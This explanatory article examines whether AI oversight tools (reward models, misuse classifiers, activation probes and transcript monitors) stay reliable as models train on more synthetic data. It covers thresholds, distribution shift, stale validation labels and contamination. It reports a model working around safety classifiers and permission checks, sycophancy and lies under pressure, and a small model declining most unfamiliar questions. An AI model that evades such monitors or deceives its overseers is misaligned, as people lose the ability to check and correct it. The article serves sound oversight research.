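# Do oversight tools calibrated on human-era data stay reliable for AI models trained on synthetic data?

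## What are the tools that watch AI models, and what does calibrating them mean?

Oversight tools score an AI model's inputs, outputs, internal computations or actions so that people can train the model, block a request or review an incident. The main ones for language models are reward models, misuse classifiers, probes and monitors. Developers fit these tools on labelled examples, or at least test them on some. Many of these examples are human-era data, meaning text written by people or by earlier models that had learned mainly from human writing.

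Newer models learn more and more from synthetic data, which is training text that a model wrote or rewrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model from September, lists synthetic data from other models among the training sources, alongside public web text and private datasets. Anthropic still has crowd workers choose between answers, so human judgement remains in the process. But a tool's accuracy is measured on particular data, and it is not yet known how much of that accuracy carries over to a model that learned from different text.

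### One request, four tools

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant, a language model that can read files and run commands. A user pastes in the source code of a login server, asks the assistant to find a flaw, and then asks for a script proving that an outsider could exploit it. The same request could come from someone who maintains the server and wants a test before fixing it, or from someone planning a break-in. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), an account of misuse detection at Google DeepMind, calls cyber attacks a particularly hard domain because harmful prompts look very much like valuable defensive requests and somewhat like everyday coding.

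A reward model does its work before the assistant meets any users. The developer samples two answers to the login-server request. Answer A explains the flaw and supplies a patch; answer B supplies a working attack script. Judges say which they prefer, and from many such comparisons the developer trains a model that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, r. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula linking these numbers to preferences:

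P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula gives A a probability of 0.88 if A scores 3 and B scores 1, or if they score 103 and 101. Only the difference counts, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Training minimises a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer the judges chose. The penalty is about 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other answer, and about 2.13 when it scores the chosen answer 2 points below.

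A training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the assistant, called the policy at this stage, towards answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true preference. They caution that the choice of pairs matters, because during training the reward model scores only on-policy answers, those that the current policy produces, whereas benchmarks mostly contain off-policy answers from other sources. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to produce. They also prove that the same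 reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers but nearly equal scores to another's.

Once the assistant is in use, a misuse classifier can check the login-server request, the assistant's answer, or both. It returns a label or a score for harmfulness, and a high enough score triggers a block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such classifiers as smaller automated systems that run during the interaction. When they block a request to Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

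A probe looks for the same danger in a different place. While the assistant processes the request, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A linear probe takes such a list, x, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b.

The probe flags a request if the score reaches a threshold. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. With x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 flags the request. The developer finds w and b by fitting them to the activations of prompts with known labels, often after averaging the activations over all the words of each prompt. The probe adds very little computation because the assistant computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes need less than one ten-thousandth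 of the computation of a language-model classifier.

A monitor covers more of the episode than the opening request. It is often a language model with written instructions, and it receives a transcript of the request, the assistant's reasoning where available, the commands it ran and their results. For example, an assistant told to test a script on a local copy could run it against a live address instead, which a check on the opening request could not catch. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents that sorts alerts by severity and passes the more serious ones to safety and security staff. Some prompted models return only a verdict, without a score. The wording of the instructions and the severity at which people step in then serve as the threshold.

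Developers also chain these tools. Kramár and colleagues gave a probe two thresholds, so that requests with low scores pass, those with high scores count as attacks, and only the uncertain ones in between go to a prompted language model. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone while using it for less than 10% of requests. But a drift in the probe's scores would change which requests reach the more expensive language model.

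### Thresholds and errors

Suppose the misuse classifier gives the login-server request a score of 0.62. Whether the request is flagged depends on the threshold someone has chosen. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that the tool flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The two rates at the chosen threshold are the tool's operating point. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so every choice of threshold trades missed harmful items against false alarms.

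Anthropic describes this trade-off in terms of a "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, the company trained another classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but conceded that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

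Judging such a change requires both the true-positive and false-positive rates. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the later Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic calls as strong as before. Blocks could have fallen because of fewer false alarms, more missed attacks or fewer risky requests. Anthropic's statement implies that the true-positive rate held up, but the block count alone is not enough to confirm that.

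Developers choose a threshold using a validation set, a collection of labelled examples that they keep out of training. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold so that a probe flags at most 1% of harmless prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold falls near the tenth-highest score, so it depends on about ten prompts. Because a different 1,000 would give a different threshold, they reshuffled the prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

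Researchers often report a single number, AUROC, that doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only ranking, so adding 1 to every score leaves it unchanged, even though harmless requests that were just below the threshold are now above it. A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many harmful prompts at a strict threshold. Before any change to the model, Shire and Kim's probe on the open model Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.917 on one public set of prompts but caught only about 40% of the harmful ones at its 1% threshold. On another set, the figures were 0.970 and 71%.

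### Two meanings of calibration

In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. About 80% of the requests that the classifier scores at 0.8 should turn out to be harmful. Likewise, when a reward model's formula gives 0.88, judges should prefer the first answer about 88% of the time.

People who run safeguards often use "calibrated" differently, to mean that the threshold delivers the error rate they chose. Shire and Kim use the word in this sense and explicitly not to mean probability calibration. A tool can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. Suppose a developer takes a classifier with well-calibrated probabilities and squares both the scores and the threshold. Squaring keeps the requests in the same order, so the tool flags the same items at the same error rates. But a score of 0.8 becomes 0.64, and the probabilities are now wrong. So when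 a developer reports having "recalibrated" a tool, it matters whether they restored the probabilities or the error rates.

### When harm is rare

How many flagged requests are actually harmful depends on how common harm is, so a reviewer can't work it out from the error rates alone. For example, a tool might catch 90% of harmful requests, flag 1% of harmless ones, and run on 100,000 requests.

If 1% of them are harmful, there are 1,000 harmful requests and the tool flags 900. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Of 1,890 flags, 900 are right, or about 48%. If only 0.1% are harmful, the tool flags 90 of 100 harmful requests and 999 of 99,900 harmless ones, and about 8% of its flags are right. The tool is the same in both cases. In general, with p as the share of harmful items,

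share of flags that are right = (p × true-positive rate) / (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

For half of all flags to be correct again at a base rate of 0.1%, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.09% while still catching the same share of true cases.

Monitors for misbehaviour by the model itself look for even rarer events. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Even at 0.01%, fewer than one in a hundred flags from the tool above would be correct. OpenAI's monitor must be running at a far stricter setting. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the top level in five months, across tens of millions of coding sessions, and many of those alerts came from the company's own deliberate tests.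 A false-positive rate of 1% would have produced at least 100,000 false alarms. Rates this low are also hard to measure. On a validation set of 1,000 harmless transcripts, a tool with a false-positive rate of 0.01% produces an average of 0.1 false alarms and a tool ten times worse produces an average of one, so a single test could easily fail to distinguish them.

### What can change around a tool

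All of these numbers describe a tool's behavior on particular data. Distribution shift is a difference between those data and the data the tool is now used on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three forms of it, where x is an input and y is its correct label. Tools that work on activations can also be affected by a fourth form.

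The inputs can change while the right label for each input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. For the coding assistant, the change might be from short typed requests to whole code repositories pasted in at once. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained only on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. A new policy with a different writing style also changes the inputs to a tool that scores answers, which is one way synthetic training could affect the tool's reliability.

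Label shift is a change in the share of harmful cases, p(y), while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. For example, a criminal forum might recommend the assistant, raising harmful requests from 0.1% to 1% of traffic. The tool's true-positive and false-positive rates would stay the same, but the share of its flags that are correct would rise from 8% to 48%. Label shift also makes the tool's probabilities inaccurate. If a developer fitted them on a set that was half harmful, a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance that a request in that set was harmful. In traffic with one harmful request per thousand, the same score means a chance of about 0.9%.

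Concept shift is a change in the correct label for a given input. The first half of the login-server request is an example. In June 2026 Anthropic listed finding security vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests its classifiers block, but by September it allowed vulnerability discovery in source code for all users of Fable 5.1. A flag on the identical request therefore counted as correct in June and as a false positive in September. Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this, because the validation set needs new labels. Shire and Kim left successive versions of Llama Guard, an open misuse classifier, out of their main comparison because the releases had changed the list of hazards as well as the model.

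In the fourth change, the text and its label stay the same, but a developer retrains the assistant, and the same login-server request now produces different activations. In the small example above, if the first entry of x falls from 2 to 1.7, the score drops from 0.6 to 0.36. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the request passes even though the probe hasn't changed. A misuse classifier that works on the text of the request would return the same score as before, so this activation shift is a direct problem only for probes and other tools that take a model's internal numbers as input. Shire and Kim measured how far real thresholds move by holding the prompts fixed and replacing the model.

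Actual releases tend to mix these changes. When Meta went from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter chat model got both new weights and default system text in front of every prompt, and Shire and Kim did not separate the two effects. They studied ordinary public updates of open models and their own fine-tuning runs. They did not vary the share of synthetic data in training, so their results show how changing a model can affect a probe, but not how much of that effect synthetic data would cause.

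## How much training data do models now write, and how does it change their output?

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, over trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns it into an assistant using example answers, preference judgements and practice tasks. Both stages now include model-written text, and most of what outsiders know about the amounts comes from developers who release their models openly.

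### How model-written text gets in

The simplest way to make synthetic training data is to have a model rewrite a web page that a person wrote, turning it into a table, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The facts then come mostly from the page and the wording from the model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve prompts for this kind of rewriting and notes that one public dataset, Nemotron-CC, already involved rephrasing two trillion tokens.

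Models also write exercises, code and textbook-like material using less human text as a source. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes one method for programming. The team gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B a known algorithm, a snippet of real code and random settings for difficulty and style, and had it write a task from them. This produced 259 million tasks. Another pipeline retrieved human-written documents on a question and had a model write a new text in a chosen genre, such as a legal memorandum or a lesson plan, which yielded 3.18 trillion tokens.

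The K2 Team collected about 250 million maths problems and had two open models solve them, which produced roughly 1.2 trillion tokens of reasoning traces (the models' written-out working) and answers. The team did not check the solutions against reference answers. It argues that a trace with a wrong result still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so discarding it would waste good data and reduce diversity.

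In post-training, developers often train a model on answers from a stronger one. The K2 Team used two stronger models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to invent tasks and work through them with tools, then trained its own models to imitate the results.

Developers can also have a model, instead of people, choose the better of two answers or score each one. Similarly, Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used 10,000 labels from a Gemini model to train a small model to judge whether a rewritten text was faithful to its source, then used its judgments as rewards. Published figures for the number of AI-written preference labels are hard to find. Token counts would understate the labels' influence, because a label of a few characters can decide which kind of answer a reward model favours.

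Finally, a model produces its own training data during reinforcement learning, and pre-training totals don't include this data. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its largest model for five domains, including search and tool use. Each copy works in a sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user. A verifier scores the outcome, and training reinforces what succeeded. *Motif 3* (2026), a report from Motif Technologies, describes a variant called on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and seven specialist teacher models supply the training signal.

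### What the published counts cover

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion parameters. *It's All Training* (2026), by the company Pleias and several universities, presents SYNTH, a corpus for training small models on synthetic text alone.

| Report | Synthetic tokens | Tokens read in pre-training | Synthetic share |
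|---|---|---|---|
| Sirovatka and colleagues | over 8 trillion generated | 17 trillion | not stated |
| *K2-Horizon*, four of six models | about 10 trillion | 22 trillion | about 45%, probably more |
| *Motif 3* | not stated | 12.5 trillion | not stated |
| *It's All Training* | almost 80 billion in the corpus | 50 to 200 billion | 100% |

The synthetic share of Trinity Large's training data is uncertain because the report does not give the number of synthetic tokens in each training mix. DatologyAI, which curated the data, generated 8 trillion synthetic tokens: about 6.5 trillion from web pages, 1 trillion in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token mix, and the smaller Trinity models were trained on a different mix of 10 trillion. If all 8 trillion went into the larger mix once, the synthetic share would be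 40%, and Trinity Large would have been trained on about 6.8 trillion synthetic tokens. The 8 trillion counts all the tokens generated, so dividing it by 17 trillion (47%) does not give the synthetic share.

The K2 figure is better supported. According to the abstract, the team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens, but the data chapter gives about 10 trillion as the amount the models trained on. The recipe supports the second reading. The mix that the final recipes are based on draws 9.9 trillion of its 22 trillion tokens (44.8%) from four largely synthetic categories: maths reasoning, code reasoning, instruction data and the genre texts. The largest K2 model trained on only 15.1 trillion tokens, with a matching overall mix, so it should have seen nearer 6.8 trillion tokens from these categories.

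Even 45% is probably too low an estimate of the synthetic share. About three quarters of the tokens the K2 Team kept from Nemotron-CC are rephrasings, translations or generated questions and answers, but the team counted them as "web". The synthetic share already includes the problem-solving trajectories with explicit reasoning, which the report says make up nearly 17% of the corpus.

About 70% of the Motif 3 corpus comes from the wider Nemotron collection, which mixes web and synthetic text. The three-quarters figure does not apply to Motif 3, because the two developers kept different parts of the collection. The synthetic share is certain for SYNTH. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 158 billion tokens, or about two passes through that corpus. The SYNTH text still derives from human writing, since the pipeline built it from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a smaller set of other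 pages.

The leading closed laboratories publish little that would let a reader calculate what share of their training data is synthetic. *It's All Training* reports that many of them have built synthetic datasets with their best models, and that none of these datasets are public. A developer checking an oversight tool for a closed model therefore usually can't find out the share for that model.

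### How model-written text differs from human text

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had twelve models answer about 15,000 prompts from a public dataset that included human-written answers. The models' answers were about three times as long on average and shared more wording with one another than the human answers did. On a scale where 100 means no shared phrasing, lexical diversity was 89 for people and 80 for models. Some of that gap could come from length, since longer answers have more chances to share a phrase. Diversity of meaning differed much less, at 0.97 for people and 0.95 for models on a scale from 0 to 1.

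Vocabulary showed a clearer gap. Linguists describe its growth with Heaps' law,

V(n) = K · n^β,

where V(n) is the number of different words in a text of n tokens and K and β are fitted constants. To take invented values, a tenfold larger corpus has about 5 times the vocabulary if β is 0.7 but only 4 times if β is 0.6. Schaffelder and Gatt found that human vocabulary grew much faster than that of any model they tested.

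They also calculated perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median perplexity was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on those of other models of similar size, and 7.0 on human answers. By this measure, models from different companies write more like one another than like people.

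Model-written text can also repeat its structure. *EPSVec* (2026) compared human film reviews with reviews from an instruction-tuned model, meaning one trained further to act as an assistant. The model's reviews had far fewer distinct three-word openings, and the proportion of new openings fell quickly as it wrote more. A language-model judge still gave the synthetic reviews higher quality scores. At a larger scale, the K2 Team found that GPT-OSS ended 73% of its programming tasks with "Good luck!" and had to remove the phrase. Patterns like these can be enough for a classifier to recognise machine-written text. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found a largely shared direction in a model's activations that separates machine-written from human text.

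How much of this repetitiveness can be avoided depends on the pipeline. The K2 Team used random settings and retrieved documents to vary its genre texts, then checked how well they compressed, since repetitive text compresses better. The final version's compressibility was close to that of natural web and code data, unlike that of an earlier version made without these measures.

Rare content is harder to preserve. Yu and Xiong had a one-billion-parameter model rephrase web documents, then sorted 500 originals and rewrites into eight topic clusters. With plain prompting, only 42.2% of the rewrites stayed in the same cluster as their source. After they trained the model to be faithful, 99.2% did. The plain rewrites were also more predictable and missed the long tail of unusual text. The experiment shows that rephrasing doesn't guarantee the same content, though a larger model might well do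 better without special training.

### What models pick up from it

Some of these habits survive training. In the K2 Team's synthetic coding sessions, the project was always in a folder called /workspace. The trained model kept looking for that folder when the project was somewhere else, and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team fixed this by varying the folder in later data. Before then, a monitor that reads commands would have recorded strange file searches that had no bad intent behind them.

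*It's All Training* makes a cleaner comparison, between three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their pre-training data (SYNTH, English Wikipedia or educational PDFs). The SYNTH model could answer multiple-choice questions without post-training. The other two gave valid answers only after post-training, and still trailed by 16 to 17 percentage points. Removing the reasoning traces from SYNTH left multiple-choice accuracy about the same but lowered the score on a test of truthfulness by 9 points.

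In the same report, the largest SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time when asked about 600 Wikipedia subjects that were not among the source articles, compared with 20% for subjects in the corpus. A web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token declined 7% of the time. When the SYNTH model did answer, its factual precision was 62%, compared with 82% for subjects in the corpus. Missing facts only partly explain the refusals, because a fifth of the main question-and-answer data was designed to teach refusing, correcting or hedging. A developer's choice of synthetic data can thus make a model more or less cautious, regardless of the amount.

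### Model collapse, and what happened when human data stayed

Research on this subject in 2023 and 2024 centred on model collapse. Researchers typically trained a model on its own output, generated new text with the retrained model, and repeated the cycle. Schaffelder and Gatt summarise the results: the output became less varied, a tail of very unlikely tokens appeared, and the models gradually got worse at predicting human text.

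A simplified calculation shows why rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in 1 of every 1,000 documents, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents loses the fact, and so does every later generation. The successor can still learn it if the developer keeps the original human documents in the training data.

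Most developers do keep them, and later results look different. Yu and Xiong trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 2.2 billion tokens of human text, about a tenth of the ideal amount for a model that size. Repeating the text until the model stopped improving gave an average score of 51.7% on nine benchmarks. Adding faithful rewrites of the same text raised the score to 55.8%, slightly above the 55.6% from fresh human text. In a smaller model, keeping all the earlier rewrites closed 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text, while training only on the newest batch closed 57%. This fits the view that replacing old data does more harm than adding synthetic data to it.

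The safe proportion is less clear. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) varied the synthetic share from 0 to 50% in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline up to a 20% share, then fell by 8 to 15% beyond 30%. However, Niklaus and colleagues used a half-synthetic mix that averaged 15.3 on twelve benchmarks, against 13.8 for the best web-only corpus they tested. The synthetic share alone is a weak guide to what a model has learned, because their result also depended heavily on the prompt used to generate the data. With the share fixed at 50%, averages ran from 11.8 for a prompt for extracting knowledge to 15.3 for one for writing maths problems.

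Training on synthetic data can change a model's output even without causing collapse. Benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are right, but phrasing can affect the output of a misuse classifier or reward model. Even Yu and Xiong's faithful rewrites differed somewhat from human text in predictability.

### Separating synthetic data from retraining

Any retraining can change a model's output, whoever wrote the new data. To find the part that synthetic data causes, a developer needs two retrained versions of the same model, one trained on human text and one on synthetic text, with the same topics and amount of training. For a frozen tool, the change in its error rate then splits into two parts:

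total change = (error after human retraining − original error) + (error after synthetic retraining − error after human retraining).

Suppose a probe's false-positive rate is 1% on the original model, 4% after retraining on human text and 5% after retraining on synthetic text. Retraining itself accounts for 3 percentage points of the increase, and synthetic data for 1. Without the model retrained on human text for comparison, the developer might attribute all 4 points to synthetic data.

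Schaffelder and Gatt came close to this design, though without an oversight tool. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on human answers, on its own answers, or on answers from several models, and measured how well the original Llama predicted each fine-tuned version's output. The original's average perplexity was 1.30 on its own output, 1.26 on output from the version trained on its own answers, 1.38 for the version trained on several models' answers, and 2.68 for the version trained on human answers. The amount of training wasn't quite equal, because the synthetic answers were longer, but training on human answers clearly changed the model's output most.

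So the size of the shift depends on the tool's reference data. The version trained on human text is the bigger change for a tool calibrated on the original model's answers, but it may well be the smaller one for a tool fitted on human writing.

Their safety tests more clearly separate the effect of synthetic data from that of retraining in general. Fine-tuning on either human or synthetic answers could weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, so the weakening came from retraining in general. But models trained on synthetic answers tended to keep their output quality, which could make their harmful answers more useful to an attacker. However, *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for authorship worked nearly as well when moved between models' base and post-trained versions, as long as they read the text itself rather than the point where the model answers.

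No published experiment appears to have varied the share of synthetic data while keeping an oversight tool fixed. Studies that vary the share measure the trained model's abilities and writing, while studies of fixed tools, such as Shire and Kim's, do not vary it. Open releases such as the K2 Team's, which includes training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, have made the experiment more feasible.

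The effect of synthetic data could depend on model size. The K2 Team compared three data mixes in which largely synthetic categories made up 45%, 59% and 62% of tokens. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters, the 62% mix scored best and the 45% mix worst. The team's scaling formulas predicted the reverse order at 31 billion parameters, and it based its final recipe on that prediction. These are benchmark scores, and the large-model figures are forecasts, but tests of oversight tools on small models could also give results that don't hold for large ones.

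## How does a validation set stop representing the model being checked?

Rerunning a frozen misuse classifier on the same validation set can't show whether it has become less reliable on new data, since the same text gets the same score. Rerunning a probe tests it on new activations from the updated model, but only for the old prompts. Live traffic doesn't help without labels either. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% without any error signal. Periodic testing might find such a problem after days or weeks, if the test contains recent cases.

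### The mix of cases changes

A test score is an average over the kinds of case in the test set, weighted by how common each kind is there:

accuracy = sum over kinds of (share of that kind × accuracy on that kind).

Suppose a reward model picks the better of two answers 95% of the time when one is plainly wrong (an easy pair) and 60% of the time when the two are close in quality. On a validation set with 90% easy pairs and 10% close pairs, it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If a new policy rarely writes a plainly wrong answer, so that 90% of its pairs are close, the same reward model scores 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.5%, even though its accuracy on each kind of pair hasn't changed.

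Training on synthetic data could shift the mix toward answer pairs that are harder for a reward model to rank. Schaffelder and Gatt found that models' answers share more wording with one another than people's answers do, which might have this effect, but they did not test how well a reward model ranks them.

If the developer has recorded accuracy separately for easy and close pairs, they can predict the 63.5% by estimating the new mix, without labelling anything new. The prediction assumes that the new policy's close pairs are no closer than the old ones. It also depends on the 60% accuracy for close pairs, which is the least certain number in the test. Only 100 of the 1,000 test pairs are close, so the 95% interval around that figure is about 10 percentage points either way. As a result, the prediction for the new policy is uncertain by about 9 points, compared with 2 points for the overall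 score of 91.5%.

### New kinds of output have no examples

Reweighting can't help with a kind of output that the validation set lacks, because there is no accuracy figure to reweight. For example, a set that contains only single answers can't be used to measure the oversight tool's accuracy when the new model works through forty commands in a row.

How much this matters depends on what the tool detects. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The data for each concept included four to six kinds of conversation. The instruction examples covered failures such as refusing without a reason and contradicting a document the user supplied. Checkervarty trained each probe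 on one kind and scored it on the others, using both model-written and real conversations. The table gives the median AUROC.

| Concept | Other kinds, generated | Other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

An instruction probe trained on one kind of failure does little better than guessing on the other kinds in real conversations. Probes can learn to detect those other kinds, since one trained on the test conversations themselves reached about 0.98. A developer who validated only on the kind used for training would not see the problem. Once someone has noticed it, just 7 to 17 examples of a kind are typically enough to give a probe half of the improvement available on that kind. The experiment changed the probe's training data and kept the watched model fixed, so it measures how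 much a gap in coverage hurts the probe's performance, not how often a new model creates one.

Gaps among the harmless examples can be just as misleading. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false claim. If every honest reply in the data had disagreed with the user, a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting agreement. They therefore used data in which 29% of the honest replies agree with a user who is right. A probe that detected only agreement would flag all of these, giving it a false-positive rate of 29%. They also argue that testing on a held-out part of the same dataset can't show whether a probe has learned the behaviour or something correlated with it, so they base their conclusions on other datasets.

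A validation set can lead a developer to choose the wrong tool. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry for labelling text as safe or unsafe. A fine-tuned classifier had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.834 on validation data but only 0.448 on the competition's shifted test data. The team calls this the "validation illusion", because choosing the version that does best on familiar data favours features that work only on such data. The team scored higher, at 0.66, by asking whether the request was harmful and whether the response contained a refusal. Drawing the validation and test data from different distributions, as Google DeepMind's Gemini team did, makes the illusion easier to detect.

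### Labels describe a model that has since changed

A validation label that describes how a model behaves, for example that a certain prompt makes it flatter the user, can become false as soon as the developer retrains the model. A label that describes a piece of text stays true, because a transcript that contains a threat will still contain it after retraining.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a rare measurement of this. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, called the observer. They used two methods to make the training labels from the original model's replies.

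Behaviour-prediction labels answer questions such as how a reply will begin. For each prompt, the researchers sampled five replies from the model, then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write questions and answers that fitted at least four of them. For the oversight labels, they gave the model a hidden trait, such as a persona, and again sampled five replies. Claude then wrote one question and answer about each reply, for example about whether it was truthful or followed the user's request.

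After the fine-tuning, the researchers took 120 of these prompts, 60 of each type, and sampled five new replies to each. Every prompt had five labels, so comparing each label with each new reply took 3,000 judgements (120 × 5 × 5). They found that 70% of the behaviour-prediction labels and 34% of the oversight labels still applied.

The 34% does not isolate the effect of retraining. An oversight label describes one reply, so it might well fail on another reply from the original model. The researchers did not resample that model to measure how often this happens. Some labels were also faulty from the start. In 15.2% of the oversight examples, the answer quoted a passage from one of the other four replies.

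The 70% is better evidence of change, because Claude was told to write labels that fit at least 80% of the original replies. But the researchers did not check whether it had done so. They also report that 78% of behaviour-prediction judgements applied, 10% applied partly and 12% did not. They don't explain how this fits with the 70%. The true loss on these labels could be quite small.

But the model's replies had clearly changed. Their median length fell from 178 to 140 words on the behaviour-prediction prompts and from 462 to 314 on the oversight prompts, even though part of the training was meant to keep the assistant close to its original behaviour. Every reported benchmark score moved by less than 6 points, so a developer who looked only at those benchmarks could have concluded that the old labels were still good.

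Labels on prompts also became outdated after fine-tuning. The original model had reliably given in to the user's opinion on 1,721 moral dilemmas. The fine-tuned model reliably did so on only 43.8% of them. It reliably kept its own opinion on 7.8%, and on the rest it was inconsistent or no longer had a stable opinion. Some of the 1,721 would probably also have changed category if the original model had been tested again. But anyone who still used them all as known cases of sycophancy would record a miss on many dilemmas where a tool was right not to flag any.

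Retraining a model can change whether the same transcript should be labeled a lie. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if the model answered the same question differently in a neutral setting. On one chemistry question, the original model chose B in 12 of 15 neutral samples but A in four of five samples under pressure, so A counted as a lie. If a retrained model chose A in both settings, the same transcript would count as honest.

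Despite this, the observer's mean AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.907 on the original model's transcripts to 0.899 on new transcripts from the fine-tuned model. The experiment fine-tuned one open model, mostly on model-written labels. It had no version trained on human text for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of synthetic data from that of retraining.

### Training data absorbs the test

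A validation set also loses its value when its items get into training data. If the oversight tool was trained on them, a high score may reflect memorization. If the model being checked was trained on them, it may handle those prompts unusually well, and the tool is then tested on milder cases than users will produce.

Developers usually look for such overlap by searching for shared runs of words, which finds copies but misses paraphrases. For example, "Find the flaw in this login code and write a script that exploits it" and "Audit this authentication module and demonstrate any weakness with a proof of concept" are much the same request but share no run of three words. Pipelines that rewrite web pages for pre-training produce trillions of tokens of paraphrased text.

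Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's open post-training data and a 1% sample of its open pre-training data for items that match a test question in substance. They found at least one match for every programming exercise in MBPP and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

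They then fine-tuned three open models on 10,000 examples each. In the contaminated version, 500 of the examples were model-written variants of half of the questions in a reasoning test. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than the clean ones on the other half, which had no variants in the training data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the clean model getting worse. Holding back half of a test set may therefore not protect that half if the training data contains variants of the rest. However, variants of a set of logic puzzles barely helped.

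This experiment controls what synthetic text a model learns from, but it measures the model's abilities, not how well oversight tools work. The direct evidence on these tools is weaker. Young (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* that ten open misuse classifiers did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones, but the new prompts may have been harder.

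### How much a small fresh sample can show

The natural response to all of these problems is to collect and label new outputs from the current model. But each label costs money, and although harmless outputs are plentiful, real cases of harm or deception can be scarce even when researchers look for them. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, tests that put Qwen3.6-27B under pressure produced 73 clear lies and 3,983 honest answers.

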